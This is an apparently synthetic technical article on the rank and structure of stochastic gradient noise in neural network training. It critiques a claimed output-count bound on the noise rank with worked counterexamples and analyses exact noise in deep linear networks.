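# Low-Rank Gradient Noise in Neural Network Training and Its Effect on Exploration

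## What is gradient noise, and what does it mean to call it low-rank?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard methods for training neural networks. A network has P adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which form a vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network's outputs fit N training examples. Training lowers the loss by moving θ a small distance against the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of L. Computing the gradient exactly requires a pass through all N examples. SGD instead estimates it from a small random batch, which takes much less computation but introduces a slight error called gradient noise.

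Researchers disagree about whether the error affects which solution training reaches or is a harmless by-product of saving computation. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, cite evidence for both views and call the question unclear. Much of the disagreement is about whether the noise perturbs the weights equally in all P directions or only in a few. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, claim that the number of noisy directions depends on the number of network outputs, C, and not on the network's width, and that random exploration therefore stays inside a small "task-relevant" subspace. Whether this claim is true can depend on the definitions of "noise", "rank" and "task-relevant", which vary in this literature.

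### From random batches to a covariance matrix

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and g for the average of all N of them, which equals the full gradient ∇L. SGD draws B examples at random, averages their gradients into a batch gradient g_B, and takes the step

θ_new = θ − η g_B = θ − η g − η (g_B − g),

where η is the learning rate. The term η g is ordinary gradient descent, and the last term is the noise. It averages to zero, because a randomly drawn example has g as its expected gradient. Its spread comes from disagreement among the examples, and the noise covariance Σ records that disagreement:

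Σ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ.

Σ is a P by P matrix. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of the single-example gradients along v.

If a model has two weights and two training examples with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1), the full gradient is their mean, (2, 1), and the examples deviate from it by (1, 0) and (−1, 0). So Σ has a single non-zero entry, a variance of 1 for the first weight. The second weight has no noise because both examples give it the same gradient. The noise in a gradient component depends on how much that component varies between examples, so a large component can have no noise and one that averages to zero can be very noisy.

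Averaging B independent draws divides the variance by B, so the batch gradient has covariance Σ/B. Each update multiplies this gradient by the learning rate η, so the noise in the update has covariance η²Σ/B. Many training programs draw batches without replacement, which multiplies the covariance by a further factor of (N − B)/(N − 1). This factor falls to zero when the batch is the whole training set. All of these factors scale every direction equally, so learning rate and batch size affect the strength of the noise but not its shape, which depends only on Σ.

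Noise is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction and anisotropic otherwise. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares the two fairly by holding the total variance fixed. The total variance is the trace of Σ, written tr Σ, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The isotropic counterpart of Σ then has variance tr Σ/P in each direction. Corlouer and colleagues call SGD noise state-dependent because Σ also changes as the weights move.

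Theorists often replace the sequence of steps with a continuous random process, the diffusion model:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (ηΣ(θ)/B)^(1/2) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, a mathematical model of how a particle moves under constant random collisions. One SGD step corresponds to a time η, during which the first term moves the weights by −η∇L and the second adds a random displacement with covariance η × ηΣ/B, the same as in the discrete update. The model assumes that the steps are small enough to treat as a continuous path, and that the noise is independent from step to step and close enough to Gaussian for its covariance to describe it completely. Both assumptions can fail, which affects where the weights can go. Replacing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix gives Langevin dynamics, the isotropic process that most studies compare SGD to.

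### The anatomy of one example's gradient

A network with C outputs maps example i to a list of C numbers, and the loss depends on the weights only through that list. The chain rule then splits the gradient into two factors:

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀ rᵢ.

The residual rᵢ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the C outputs. For squared loss (half the squared error), it is the prediction minus the target. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The output Jacobian Jᵢ is a C by P matrix whose entries measure how much each output on example i changes as each weight changes. The gradient for a single example is therefore a linear combination of only C vectors, the rows of Jᵢ, with the entries of rᵢ as coefficients. But each example has its own Jacobian, so two examples generally combine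 different sets of C vectors.

The factorisation also explains why the noise tends to shrink as training succeeds. If the network fits every example exactly under squared loss, all the residuals are zero, so all the gradients and Σ are zero too. More generally, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) proves that the total variance is at most a constant times the loss if the Jacobians stay bounded. It calls this assumption unrealistic for deep networks, because the Jacobian of the earlier layers grows with the weights of the last one, and offers a weaker bound in which the factor multiplying the loss can grow with the weights. Random errors in the targets, known as label noise, can keep the residuals, and hence the gradient noise, nonzero at a minimum.

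### Four things "low-rank" can mean

The eigenvectors of Σ are P perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the noise along the corresponding direction. The rank of Σ is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

By that strict measure, gradient noise in large networks is always low-rank. Σ is a sum of N rank-one matrices, so, as Wojtowytsch notes, its rank cannot exceed N, however many outputs the network has. The deviations gᵢ − g add up to zero, which lowers the limit to N − 1. The image classifier ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the standard training set CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images in ten classes, so at least 99.5 per cent of the directions in weight space have no noise at any given moment. Up to 49,999 directions can still be noisy, whereas a limit set by the number of outputs would allow only about ten.

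Empirical papers usually have something looser in mind. Some point to a gap in the spectrum, with a few outlier eigenvalues standing far above a bulk of small ones. Others report what share of the total variance the top few directions hold. A third option is the effective rank,

(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it comes to exactly m. Large eigenvalues dominate the denominator, so a long tail of small ones raises the result less than one might expect.

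These measures can disagree widely. Suppose Σ has ten eigenvalues of 1 and a million eigenvalues of 0.00001. Each outlier is 100,000 times larger than a bulk eigenvalue, so an ordinary plot of the spectrum would show ten spikes and a flat line. Yet the bulk eigenvalues sum to 10, as much as the outliers, so half the variance lies in directions that look empty on the plot. The effective rank is 20² divided by 10.0001, or about 40.

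Even "effective rank" has no single definition. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), which studies how corrupted labels spread out the gradient spectrum, links effective rank to the spectrum's entropy. The usual formula of that kind rescales the eigenvalues to sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026), working with the covariance of data and not of gradients, adds up λ/(λ + α) over all eigenvalues λ, where α is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Applied to the same invented spectrum, the measures give:

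| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 1,000,010 |
| Ratio of outliers to bulk | 100,000 |
| Share of variance in the top ten directions | 50% |
| Effective rank, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) | about 40 |
| Effective rank from entropy | about 6,300 |
| Sum of λ/(λ + α), with α = 1 | about 15 |
| Sum of λ/(λ + α), with α = 0.00001 | about 500,000 |

For questions about exploration, comparing this noise with isotropic noise is more informative than any of these figures. Isotropic noise with the same total variance of 20 would have a variance of about 0.00002 in each of the 1,000,010 directions. The noise here has 50,000 times that variance in each of the ten outlier directions and half of it in each bulk direction. It is extremely anisotropic, but it still moves the weights through the bulk with half the variance of isotropic noise, so an outlier gap alone is not evidence that the other directions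 have little noise.

Real spectra may have no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) reports that the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance follow a power law, declining steadily with a long tail. The number of directions counted as noisy then depends heavily on the chosen cutoff.

### Four places to measure the noise

The noise also has a different dimension depending on where in the computation one looks for it.

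Each example has a residual of C numbers at the outputs, so for any network, the covariance of the residuals is a C by C matrix with rank at most C.

The features, one step before the outputs, are the k activations of the last hidden layer, where k is the layer's width. The network multiplies them by a C by k readout matrix W to produce the outputs. The derivative of the loss with respect to the features of example i is Wᵀrᵢ, which is a linear combination of the C rows of W. These derivatives therefore lie in a subspace of at most C dimensions, however wide the layer is. This is the argument behind Li and Huang's bound of C in feature space.

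The feature kernel K is the N by N matrix of inner products between the features of the N training examples. It records which examples the network treats as similar, and its rows correspond to examples rather than weights. Li and Huang's main theory concerns how K evolves, and they state a limit of 2C on the rank of the noise in that evolution.

SGD acts on the parameters, where the noise is the spread of the vectors Jᵢᵀrᵢ, and the rank bound from the outputs does not carry over. The readout applies the same linear map to every example, so it cannot raise the rank of what passes through it. Each of the N examples has its own Jacobian, however, and together these different maps can raise the rank. Linear regression with one output and 100 inputs shows this. Each residual is a single number, so the noise at the output has rank one. The gradient for example i is that number times the input vector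 xᵢ, so with a thousand varied inputs the gradients span all 100 dimensions of weight space. A correct theorem about K or the features may therefore place no such limit on the rank of Σ.

### Curvature, and sharp and flat minima

Many claims about the noise compare it with the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the P by P matrix of second derivatives of L, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its eigenvectors. Moving a short distance s from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². If s is 0.1, the loss rises by about 5 when λ is 1,000 and by about 0.005 when λ is 1. A minimum is called sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises slowly.

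In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) find across the studies they review that the Hessians of trained networks, like the invented Σ above, have a few large outlier eigenvalues and a broad bulk close to zero. The span of the top eigenvectors is called the dominant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it is the bulk subspace.

It is tempting to treat Σ and H as the same object, since both have outliers and both contain the Jacobians. For squared loss the Hessian is

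H = (1/N) ∑ᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ + a term proportional to the residuals,

while the noise covariance is

Σ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ Jᵢᵀ rᵢrᵢᵀ Jᵢ − ggᵀ.

Σ differs from the first part of H because the residuals weight the noise towards examples that the network still gets wrong. When the residuals reach zero, Σ becomes zero but the first part of H remains, so a minimum that fits the data perfectly can be arbitrarily sharp and have no gradient noise.

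Huang and Deng point out that, in networks with common activation functions such as ReLU (which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), one can rescale the weights and change the sharpness, or curvature, without changing the function. This is a problem because a popular hypothesis holds that flat minima generalise better, meaning that networks found there do better on new data. For example, if one multiplies the weights going into a ReLU neuron by ten, bias included, and divides the weights coming out of it by ten, every output stays the same, but for squared loss the curvature along each outgoing weight rises a hundredfold.

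### What counts as a "task-relevant" direction

Li and Huang use the phrase for directions fixed by the labels. If the training targets are arranged in a table with N rows and C columns, each column is a vector with one entry per training example, and the columns together span at most C dimensions. These directions lie in the space on which the kernel K acts, so each one is a pattern across examples and does not by itself determine a direction for the weights.

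A second usage of "low-rank" refers to weight space. Averaging the gradients gᵢ within each of the C classes gives C vectors, which span a subspace of at most C dimensions. This subspace captures how the average gradient differs between classes, but it leaves out variation among examples of the same class. That variation also contributes to Σ, and the number of classes does not limit its rank.

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) instead studied the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. In their experiments, the gradient soon lay mostly within this subspace, which changed little over long stretches of training. They suggested that learning may happen mostly there.

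The simplest meaning is a direction in which movement lowers the loss, which can be tested by restricting updates to a subspace and seeing whether training continues. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) describes such a test for Local SGD, in which several machines train copies of a network separately and average them at intervals. The loss stalled or diverged when updates were restricted to the dominant subspace, which contains the directions of highest curvature. When updates were restricted to the bulk, the remaining directions, training closely matched the unrestricted run and sometimes converged slightly faster. In these runs, then, progress did not depend on movement in the directions of highest curvature.

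## Is the rank of the noise bounded by the number of outputs?

Li and Huang's bound, that the rank is at most the number of outputs C, is correct only for the error signal that reaches the features of the last hidden layer, which varies in at most C dimensions at any one step. Their main theorem applies the bound to the feature kernel K, where it is wrong. It also does not hold for the weights, which SGD changes. For K and the weights, the number of training examples sets the general limit.

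### The model and the claim

Li and Huang leave all the weights below the last hidden layer out of their model and treat the features themselves as free variables, so training can move the features of one example without affecting any other. If Φ is the k by N matrix with one column of features per example, the readout W gives the outputs WΦ, and training minimises

loss(WΦ, Y) + (ρ/2)‖W‖² + (μ/2)‖Φ‖².

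Y holds the targets, and the loss is any convex function, summed over the examples. The other two terms are L2 regularisation, which penalises large readout weights with strength ρ and large features with strength μ. For much of the theory, the paper also assumes that the readout learns much faster than the features, so W is always optimal for the current Φ.

In this model the penalty shrinks whatever part of the features the readout does not use, and the kernel K = ΦᵀΦ ends training with rank at most C. That result concerns training without noise. Random batches might undo the compression by pushing K in arbitrary directions, and Li and Huang offer three theorems to show that they do not:

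- Theorem 12: for any convex loss with C outputs, the covariance of the noise in K has rank at most 2C, and this tightens towards C near a stationary point, where the full gradient vanishes.
- Theorem 13: multiplying the noise by a symmetric positive definite matrix, which stands in for the effect of a real architecture and optimiser, does not raise the rank above 2C.
- Theorem 15: the noise in the derivatives with respect to the features has a covariance of rank at most C at every step, whatever the value of W and without the assumption of a fast readout.

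They call the consequence restricted diffusion. In a diffusion model of the kernel, noise moves K only along directions where its covariance is non-zero. If the labels determine these directions and there are at most 2C of them, only the deterministic pull of the regularisation acts on the rest. This conclusion needs the covariance to have low rank, but the proof of Theorem 12 establishes only that each individual noise matrix has low rank, which is not enough.

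### Where the proof for the kernel fails

The proof, which Li and Huang write out for squared loss, starts from the N by C matrix R of residuals, with one row per example. The full-batch force on K is RRᵀ, apart from factors that do not affect its rank. For a random batch, they keep the rows of R that belong to the batch, multiply them by N/B and set all other rows to zero. If R̃ is the result, the noise matrix is

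R̃R̃ᵀ − RRᵀ.

The first part of the argument correctly shows that every noise matrix has rank at most 2C. R and R̃ have only C columns each, so each product has rank at most C, and the rank of a difference is at most the sum of the two ranks.

To form the covariance, one writes the N² entries of each noise matrix as a single vector. The rank of the covariance is the number of dimensions that these vectors span across all possible batches, after subtracting their mean. The rank of each matrix does not limit this number. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one, but the entry can go in four places, and the four resulting matrices span all four dimensions.

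There is a counterexample with one output, four training examples and a batch size of one. Suppose all four residuals equal 1. If SGD draws the first example, R̃ is the column (4, 0, 0, 0), and R̃R̃ᵀ has 16 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else. For the other three draws, the 16 is in the second, third or fourth position on the diagonal. RRᵀ is the same for every draw, so it drops out of the covariance. The average of the four matrices has a 4 in each diagonal position, and the deviations from it have the diagonals (12, −4, −4, −4), (−4, 12, −4, −4) and so on. The four deviations sum to zero, but any three are linearly independent, so the covariance has rank three, which exceeds the theorem's limit of two.

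Each diagonal entry has a variance of 48 and each pair of entries has a covariance of −16, which gives three eigenvalues of 64; the rest are zero. The noise is equally strong in all three directions, so the effective rank is also three.

This holds whenever the residuals are non-zero, even if they are unequal. With N examples and a batch size of one, drawing example i gives a matrix proportional to eᵢeᵢᵀ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the covariance has rank N − 1. Adding outputs only changes the size of the one non-zero entry, so the rank stays the same. For the 50,000 images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, Theorem 12 gives a limit of 20, while the noise it describes would have rank 49,999. In the main text, Li and Huang also multiply the noise matrix on both sides by the inverse of K + ρI, but this operation is invertible, so it doesn't change the number of dimensions.

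The bound fails by a wider margin when the batch is larger. With one output and two distinct examples per batch, the pair i and j produces a non-zero entry at position (i, j) that no other pair produces. All N(N − 1)/2 possible draws are then linearly independent, and the rank is one less than the number of draws, which is five for four examples and about 1.25 billion for CIFAR-10. According to the appendix, the bound of 2C holds even as "the network width N" goes to infinity, but N in this model is the number of examples, and the rank grows with it.

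Li and Huang's second argument, which goes from the single matrices to the covariance, rests on the false claim that every noise matrix lies in the column space of R because R̃ is a masked copy of R. The mask removes rows, which changes the column space. In the example, R is the column (1, 1, 1, 1), so its column space contains only multiples of that column, and (4, 0, 0, 0) is not one of them. Even if the claim were true, it would not give a bound of 2C, because symmetric matrices whose columns lie in a C-dimensional space can span C(C + 1)/2 dimensions, which is 55 for ten outputs.

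The masked estimate is also biased, so the "noise" does not average to zero. In the example, all sixteen entries of RRᵀ are 1, but the average over the four draws has 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The diagonal is too large by a factor of N/B because the proof scales the residuals by N/B before multiplying them by themselves. The off-diagonal entries, which involve pairs of examples, never appear with a batch size of one, so no single rescaling can correct both errors.

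One might hope that a better estimate would rescue the theorem. SGD changes the features by an amount that is linear in the residuals. So for a fixed readout, and to first order in the learning rate, the random part of the change in K is proportional to

(R̃ − R)Ŷᵀ + Ŷ(R̃ − R)ᵀ,

where Ŷ is the N by C matrix of predictions. This is the random-batch version of the equation that Li and Huang themselves derive for K, and it has no bias, because R̃ averages to R. Each of these matrices again has rank at most 2C. But take one output, with non-zero residuals and a prediction vector ŷ that is not zero. The N single-example draws are again linearly independent, because one can recover any vector v from vŷᵀ + ŷvᵀ. The covariance has rank N − 1, and since larger batches only average these matrices, they do not change that. The theorem itself is therefore false for the natural definition of kernel noise,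 and a different proof would not help.

The claim that the rank approaches C near a stationary point fails in the model's steady state. With squared loss and one output, the residuals there are proportional to the targets. They are nonzero because regularisation prevents the network from fitting the targets exactly. If the targets are +1 and −1, as they might be for two classes, all residuals have the same size, and the masked noise matrices match those of the counterexample up to a constant factor.

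Theorem 13 is correct but does not help establish a bound of 2C. An invertible matrix preserves the dimension of a space, so it would preserve such a bound if there were one, but it preserves a rank of N − 1 too. It can also rotate the space. Li and Huang accept that an architecture may rotate the noise, but restricted diffusion requires the noise to stay in the directions that the labels determine, and rotated noise may not.

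### What the readout does limit

Theorem 15 holds because the feature derivatives Wᵀrᵢ of all examples lie in the row space of the same W, as do their averages and deviations from the average. The rank limit of C therefore holds for any batch size and any architecture below the readout.

For a softmax classifier with C classes, the limit is C − 1, because the predicted probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so the entries of each residual vector sum to zero. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, but when it trains on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the gradient backpropagated to those features varies in at most nine dimensions at each step.

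This limit applies only to the current W, which changes during training, and it is informative only if there are fewer outputs than features, which isn't true of many language models. It also counts directions in feature space for one example at a time, whereas the kernel argument depends on the noise in the whole k by N matrix Φ. With a batch size of one, each draw changes a different column of Φ, so the rank of that noise can again reach N − 1.

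Li and Huang add that training turns the rows of W towards the principal components of the labels, so the noise points into the task-relevant subspace. But the rows of W are lists of k feature weights, while the principal components of the labels are patterns across examples or outputs. These vectors lie in different spaces, and a bound on the rows does not by itself constrain the principal components.

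A further gap separates the derivative with respect to the features from the way the features move. In the free-feature model the two coincide, since gradient descent moves each column of Φ directly along its own derivative. In a real network the features move only because the weights below them move. Writing φᵢ for the features of example i, one step on that example changes the features of example j by approximately

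−η (∂φⱼ/∂θ)(∂φᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ Wᵀrᵢ.

The product of the two Jacobians is a k by k matrix, and it can map Wᵀrᵢ to a vector outside the row space of W. For example, in a network with a single hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, one output and readout weights (1, 1), the derivatives with respect to the features are always multiples of (1, 1). But if only the first neuron is active on example i, only that neuron's incoming weights receive a gradient, and the step moves the features of other examples along (1, 0) or not at all.

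The paper extends its noise theorem to Muon, an optimiser that keeps the directions in a gradient matrix but equalises their strengths. The part about features still holds, because Muon keeps the columns of the gradient in the row space of W. The part about K makes the same mistake as Theorem 12, inferring the rank of a covariance from the rank of each matrix.

### Why the limit does not reach the weights

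On a single example, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input vector and the vector of derivatives backpropagated from the layers above. This gradient is a rank-one matrix, but its direction in weight space depends on both vectors, so examples with different inputs give different directions even if the derivatives from above are the same. Across examples, if the derivatives span s dimensions and the inputs span d, the outer products can span up to s × d dimensions.

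ReLU also increases s, because it passes derivatives through the neurons that were active on an example and replaces the others with zero. Suppose a network has one output and three hidden neurons with readout weights (1, 1, 1). Every derivative at the features is then a multiple of (1, 1, 1). If three examples each activate a single, different neuron, the derivatives below the ReLU are multiples of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which span three dimensions. A single step of backpropagation can therefore take the noise from one dimension to the full width of the layer, and the varied inputs then multiply the number of dimensions again.

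*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a network with linear activations, the rank of any layer's gradient matrix is at most the width of the narrowest layer, including the output layer. This bound applies to the gradient matrix, which has a different rank from the noise. A linear classifier with ten outputs therefore never has a gradient matrix of rank above ten, however wide its hidden layers are. The paper also tested a linear network whose layers all had 128 neurons, and found that narrowing the middle layer to 16 limited the rank of the gradients in the other layers too.

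This bound applies to the gradient from one batch. The next batch can produce another matrix of rank ten with different rows and columns, and the noise covariance includes the directions of both. Even in a linear network, a layer's noise can span up to C dimensions for each of the layer's inputs.

The limit on the rank of the gradient matrix itself is looser in nonlinear networks. Baker and colleagues put a two-neuron bottleneck into networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of zero, which is ordinary ReLU, the nonlinearity restored only part of the lost gradient rank. As the slope approached one and the network became linear, the rank fell back to that of the bottleneck.

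Sharing weights has a similar effect, because the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for every time step in a recurrent layer or every image position in a convolutional layer. In a recurrent network with a two-unit bottleneck, 50 time steps raise the limit on the gradient's rank from 2 to 100.

In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) analyze a single-output network whose noise covariance can be written down explicitly. The network has two layers and sees one fresh Gaussian input at each step, and the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. Each first-layer update is the outer product of the input and a vector with one entry per hidden neuron. They focus on the part of this update outside the target's directions, which carries no information about the target.

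They replace this part with its mean plus Gaussian noise of matching covariance. For smooth activation functions, they prove that the modified algorithm has the same test error as SGD throughout training, in the limit where the width and the input dimension grow together. The covariance of the Gaussian noise is

Γ ⊗ P⊥,

where Γ is a k by k matrix over the hidden neurons, P⊥ projects onto the input directions that do not affect the target, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, whose rank is the product of the two ranks. One of their simulations has 1,000 input dimensions and a target that depends on one of them. There P⊥ has rank 999, so the noise covers at least 999 dimensions of weight space even if Γ has rank one. The network has one output, and all of these input directions are irrelevant to the task by construction.

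This noise still has structure. Demir and Doğan split its covariance across neurons into a nearly isotropic part and an approximately low-rank part induced by the target. The second part leaves a visible trace in the weights over training. In the same simulation, the matrix of inner products between the neurons' weights outside the target's direction had a largest eigenvalue of about 63. This was far above the spectrum's initial upper edge of 4, but it accounted for only about 5.5 per cent of the total variance of those weights.

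### The limits that do hold for the weights

For all the weights together, the only general limit on the rank is the earlier one, the smaller of N − 1 and P. Wojtowytsch presents a version of it as a low-rank result for overparameterised networks, under three conditions. P must exceed NC, for any desired outputs on the N training inputs there must be some setting of the weights that produces them, and the outputs must have P − NC + 1 continuous derivatives with respect to the weights. According to the lemma, the rank of Σ is then at most N for all weights, "independently of k".

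The limit in that lemma does not depend on the number of outputs, which the lemma calls k. A reader who is used to k meaning the width could mistake the lemma for support of Li and Huang. The proof only counts the rank-one matrices that make up Σ and uses none of the three conditions, so the limit also holds for ReLU networks, which are not smooth enough to meet the third. Overparameterisation only affects whether a rank of N counts as low, since N is small compared with P in overparameterised networks.

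Wojtowytsch also shows that, under the same conditions and for almost all targets, the weights that fit the data exactly form a surface of dimension P − NC. Adding outputs lowers this dimension but does not change the limit on the rank of the noise.

A derivation in *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) gives NC < P as a condition for the noise to miss some directions, but N ≤ P is enough. The derivation also shows that weight decay, the usual form of L2 regularisation, leaves Σ unchanged at any given weights, because it adds the same vector to every example's gradient. It can therefore affect the noise only by changing which weights training reaches.

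For individual layers, the rank sometimes has a smaller upper bound than N − 1. The gradient of a softmax readout on example i is rᵢφᵢᵀ, the outer product of the C residuals and the k features. The residuals span at most C − 1 dimensions, so these gradients span at most (C − 1)k. With ten classes and 512 features, the bound is 4,608, and the layer has 5,120 weights. Doubling the number of features doubles the bound to 9,216. So even in the layer closest to the outputs, the possible rank of the noise grows with the width of the network.

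For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the limits are:

| Where one measures the noise | Limit on the rank | Value | Depends on width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives with respect to last-layer features | C − 1 | 9 | No |
| Readout weights | (C − 1)k, or N − 1 if smaller | 4,608 | Yes, up to N − 1 |
| All weights | N − 1, or P if smaller | 49,999 | Only if P is below N − 1 |
| Kernel K, to first order in η | N − 1 | 49,999 | No |

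The actual rank can be much lower than these limits, and in one special case the number of outputs does limit it for the readout weights. In the steady state of Li and Huang's model, with squared loss and one target column per class, all examples of a class have identical features and therefore identical residuals. The readout gradient then takes only C distinct values, one per class, so its covariance has rank at most C − 1. Real classifiers tend towards this arrangement, known as neural collapse, late in training. As long as the examples within a class still differ slightly, the strict rank can stay high while most of the readout noise lies in a few directions. Earlier layers can keep more of their noisy directions because two images of the same class still give them different inputs.

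## What does the noise look like in deep linear networks, where it can be computed exactly?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network computes

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x = Wx.

In this section, L is the number of layers, and W is the product of all the weight matrices, not just the readout. A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it can only compute linear functions, and its noise covariance Σ has an exact formula. Its training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each matrix depends on all the others. The upper bound on the rank of Σ doesn't depend on the width, which is what Li and Huang claimed in their own setting, but it is far larger than C.

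### Learning one mode at a time

Theorists usually let a fixed "teacher" matrix M generate the targets, so that y = Mx, with or without label noise. M has C rows and d₀ columns, one column per input coordinate. The goal of training is to make W equal to M, and Δ = M − W measures what the network still has to learn.

A singular value decomposition splits M into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its singular value s is the strength of the link between them. The amplitude w = uᵀWv is the strength of the same link in the network, which starts near zero and should reach s by the end of training.

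Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the noiseless case for two layers. They assumed infinitely small steps, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that keep the modes separate. Each amplitude then follows its own equation,

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to w, which is still small, and slow again at the end because the gap s − w closes. Strong modes grow sooner and faster. If three modes have strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 and all start at w = 0.001, they reach half their final amplitude at times 3.5, 4.7 and 7.5, where one unit of time is 1/η steps. The loss therefore falls in stages separated by plateaus. On each plateau the weights stay near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle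 learning.

In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks that started from small random weights followed these curves closely. A network with a nonlinear (tanh) activation function also did, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

### A limit that does not depend on the width

Without label noise, the residual on an example x is Wx − Mx = −Δx. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to W is then −Δxxᵀ, a matrix with C rows and d₀ columns. SGD changes W only through the P weights in the layers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of W's entries with respect to those weights, and let vec stack the columns of a matrix into one long vector. By the chain rule, the gradient on this example is

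g = −Jᵀ vec(Δxxᵀ).

Unlike the Jacobians of a general network, J is the same for every example, so it cannot raise the rank.

It remains to count the dimensions that the matrices Δxxᵀ span. Every column of such a matrix is a multiple of Δx, so it lies in the column space of Δ, which has rank(Δ) dimensions. There are d₀ columns, so

rank(Σ) ≤ rank(Δ) × d₀ ≤ C × d₀.

For images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes, d₀ is 784 and the limit on the rank of the noise is 7,840. A two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons has 406,528 weights for this task, so at least 98 per cent of the directions in weight space have no noise at any given moment. Doubling the width doubles the number of weights but leaves the limit at 7,840. The noise is therefore low-rank relative to the number of weights, whatever the size of the training set, although the limit is still 784 times the number of outputs.

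The rank of the noise can come very close to this limit. It falls short only because xxᵀ is symmetric, which removes ρ(ρ − 1)/2 dimensions when Δ has rank ρ. In the image example, the rank is exactly 7,795 if there are enough varied examples, the hidden layers are at least C neurons wide and the weights are in general position.

The limit falls as the network learns. If M has 12 rows, 12 columns and three modes, and we ignore the tiny starting weights, the limit is 36 at first, then 24, 12 and finally 0 as the network completes one mode after another. In practice w only approaches s, so the variance in the corresponding directions shrinks, but the strict rank may not change.

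Label noise prevents this decline. It adds a random vector to the residual, so the columns are no longer confined to the column space of Δ. The gradient noise can then keep its full C × d₀ dimensions even when W equals M.

In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023) also find that the noise in a two-layer linear network is generally rank-deficient, and attribute this to the coupling between the layers. A change in W moves both layers in proportions that the current weights determine, so the noise cannot move them independently.

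### The noise in a single mode

Corlouer and colleagues derive the whole covariance for networks of any depth. They assume uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of unit variance and draw fresh examples at every step, so the training set is in effect infinite. In matrix form, their result is

Σ = Jᵀ [(I ⊗ Δ)(I + T)(I ⊗ Δ)ᵀ + I ⊗ Σ_ε] J.

T is the matrix that turns vec(A) into vec(Aᵀ), and Σ_ε is the covariance of the label noise across the C outputs. The first term in the brackets, the data-mismatch term, arises because each example's gradient reflects the gap Δ only along that example's input, so different examples give different corrections to W. This term is zero when Δ is zero. The second term, the label-noise term, does not depend on Δ. Both terms are multiplied by J, so the noise also becomes very small when the weights are close to zero, as they are at the start of training.

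To follow one mode, Corlouer and colleagues add two assumptions:

- Balance: W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers, so that each layer carries an equal share, w^(1/L), of every mode.
- Alignment: W links each input pattern v only to its own output pattern u, so the modes do not mix.

A mode then behaves like a product of L equal numbers, and its noise takes only a few steps to work out. Write x for the input's component along v, and ε for the label noise along u, with variance σ². One example calls for a correction to w of (s − w)x² + εx. The derivative of w with respect to each of the L numbers is w^((L−1)/L). This derivative enters twice, first in the gradient for each number and then in the effect of that number's change on w. One step therefore changes w by

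ηL w^(2(L−1)/L) [(s − w)x² + εx].

The square of a standard Gaussian variable has a variance of 2, so the bracket has a variance of 2(s − w)² + σ². Averaging over a batch of B examples, and dividing by the time η that a step represents, gives the diffusion coefficient, which is the variance that the noise adds to w per unit of time:

D = (η/B) L² (2(s − w)² + σ²) w^(4(L−1)/L).

For two layers without label noise, this is

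D = 8(η/B) w²(s − w)².

The noise is zero at w = 0, peaks at w = s/2 and returns to zero at w = s. The peak height is proportional to s⁴, so a mode of strength 1.0 has a peak 39 times as high as one of strength 0.4. Noise along the modes is therefore very uneven, even among the directions the task requires.

At any depth, without label noise, D equals 2η/B times the square of the speed at which the gradient alone moves w. The noise in a mode is therefore largest when the network is learning that mode fastest, which with four layers is at w = 0.6s. SGD does little exploration in the usual sense, because it hardly perturbs a mode that the network has not begun to learn and stops perturbing one that the network has finished learning.

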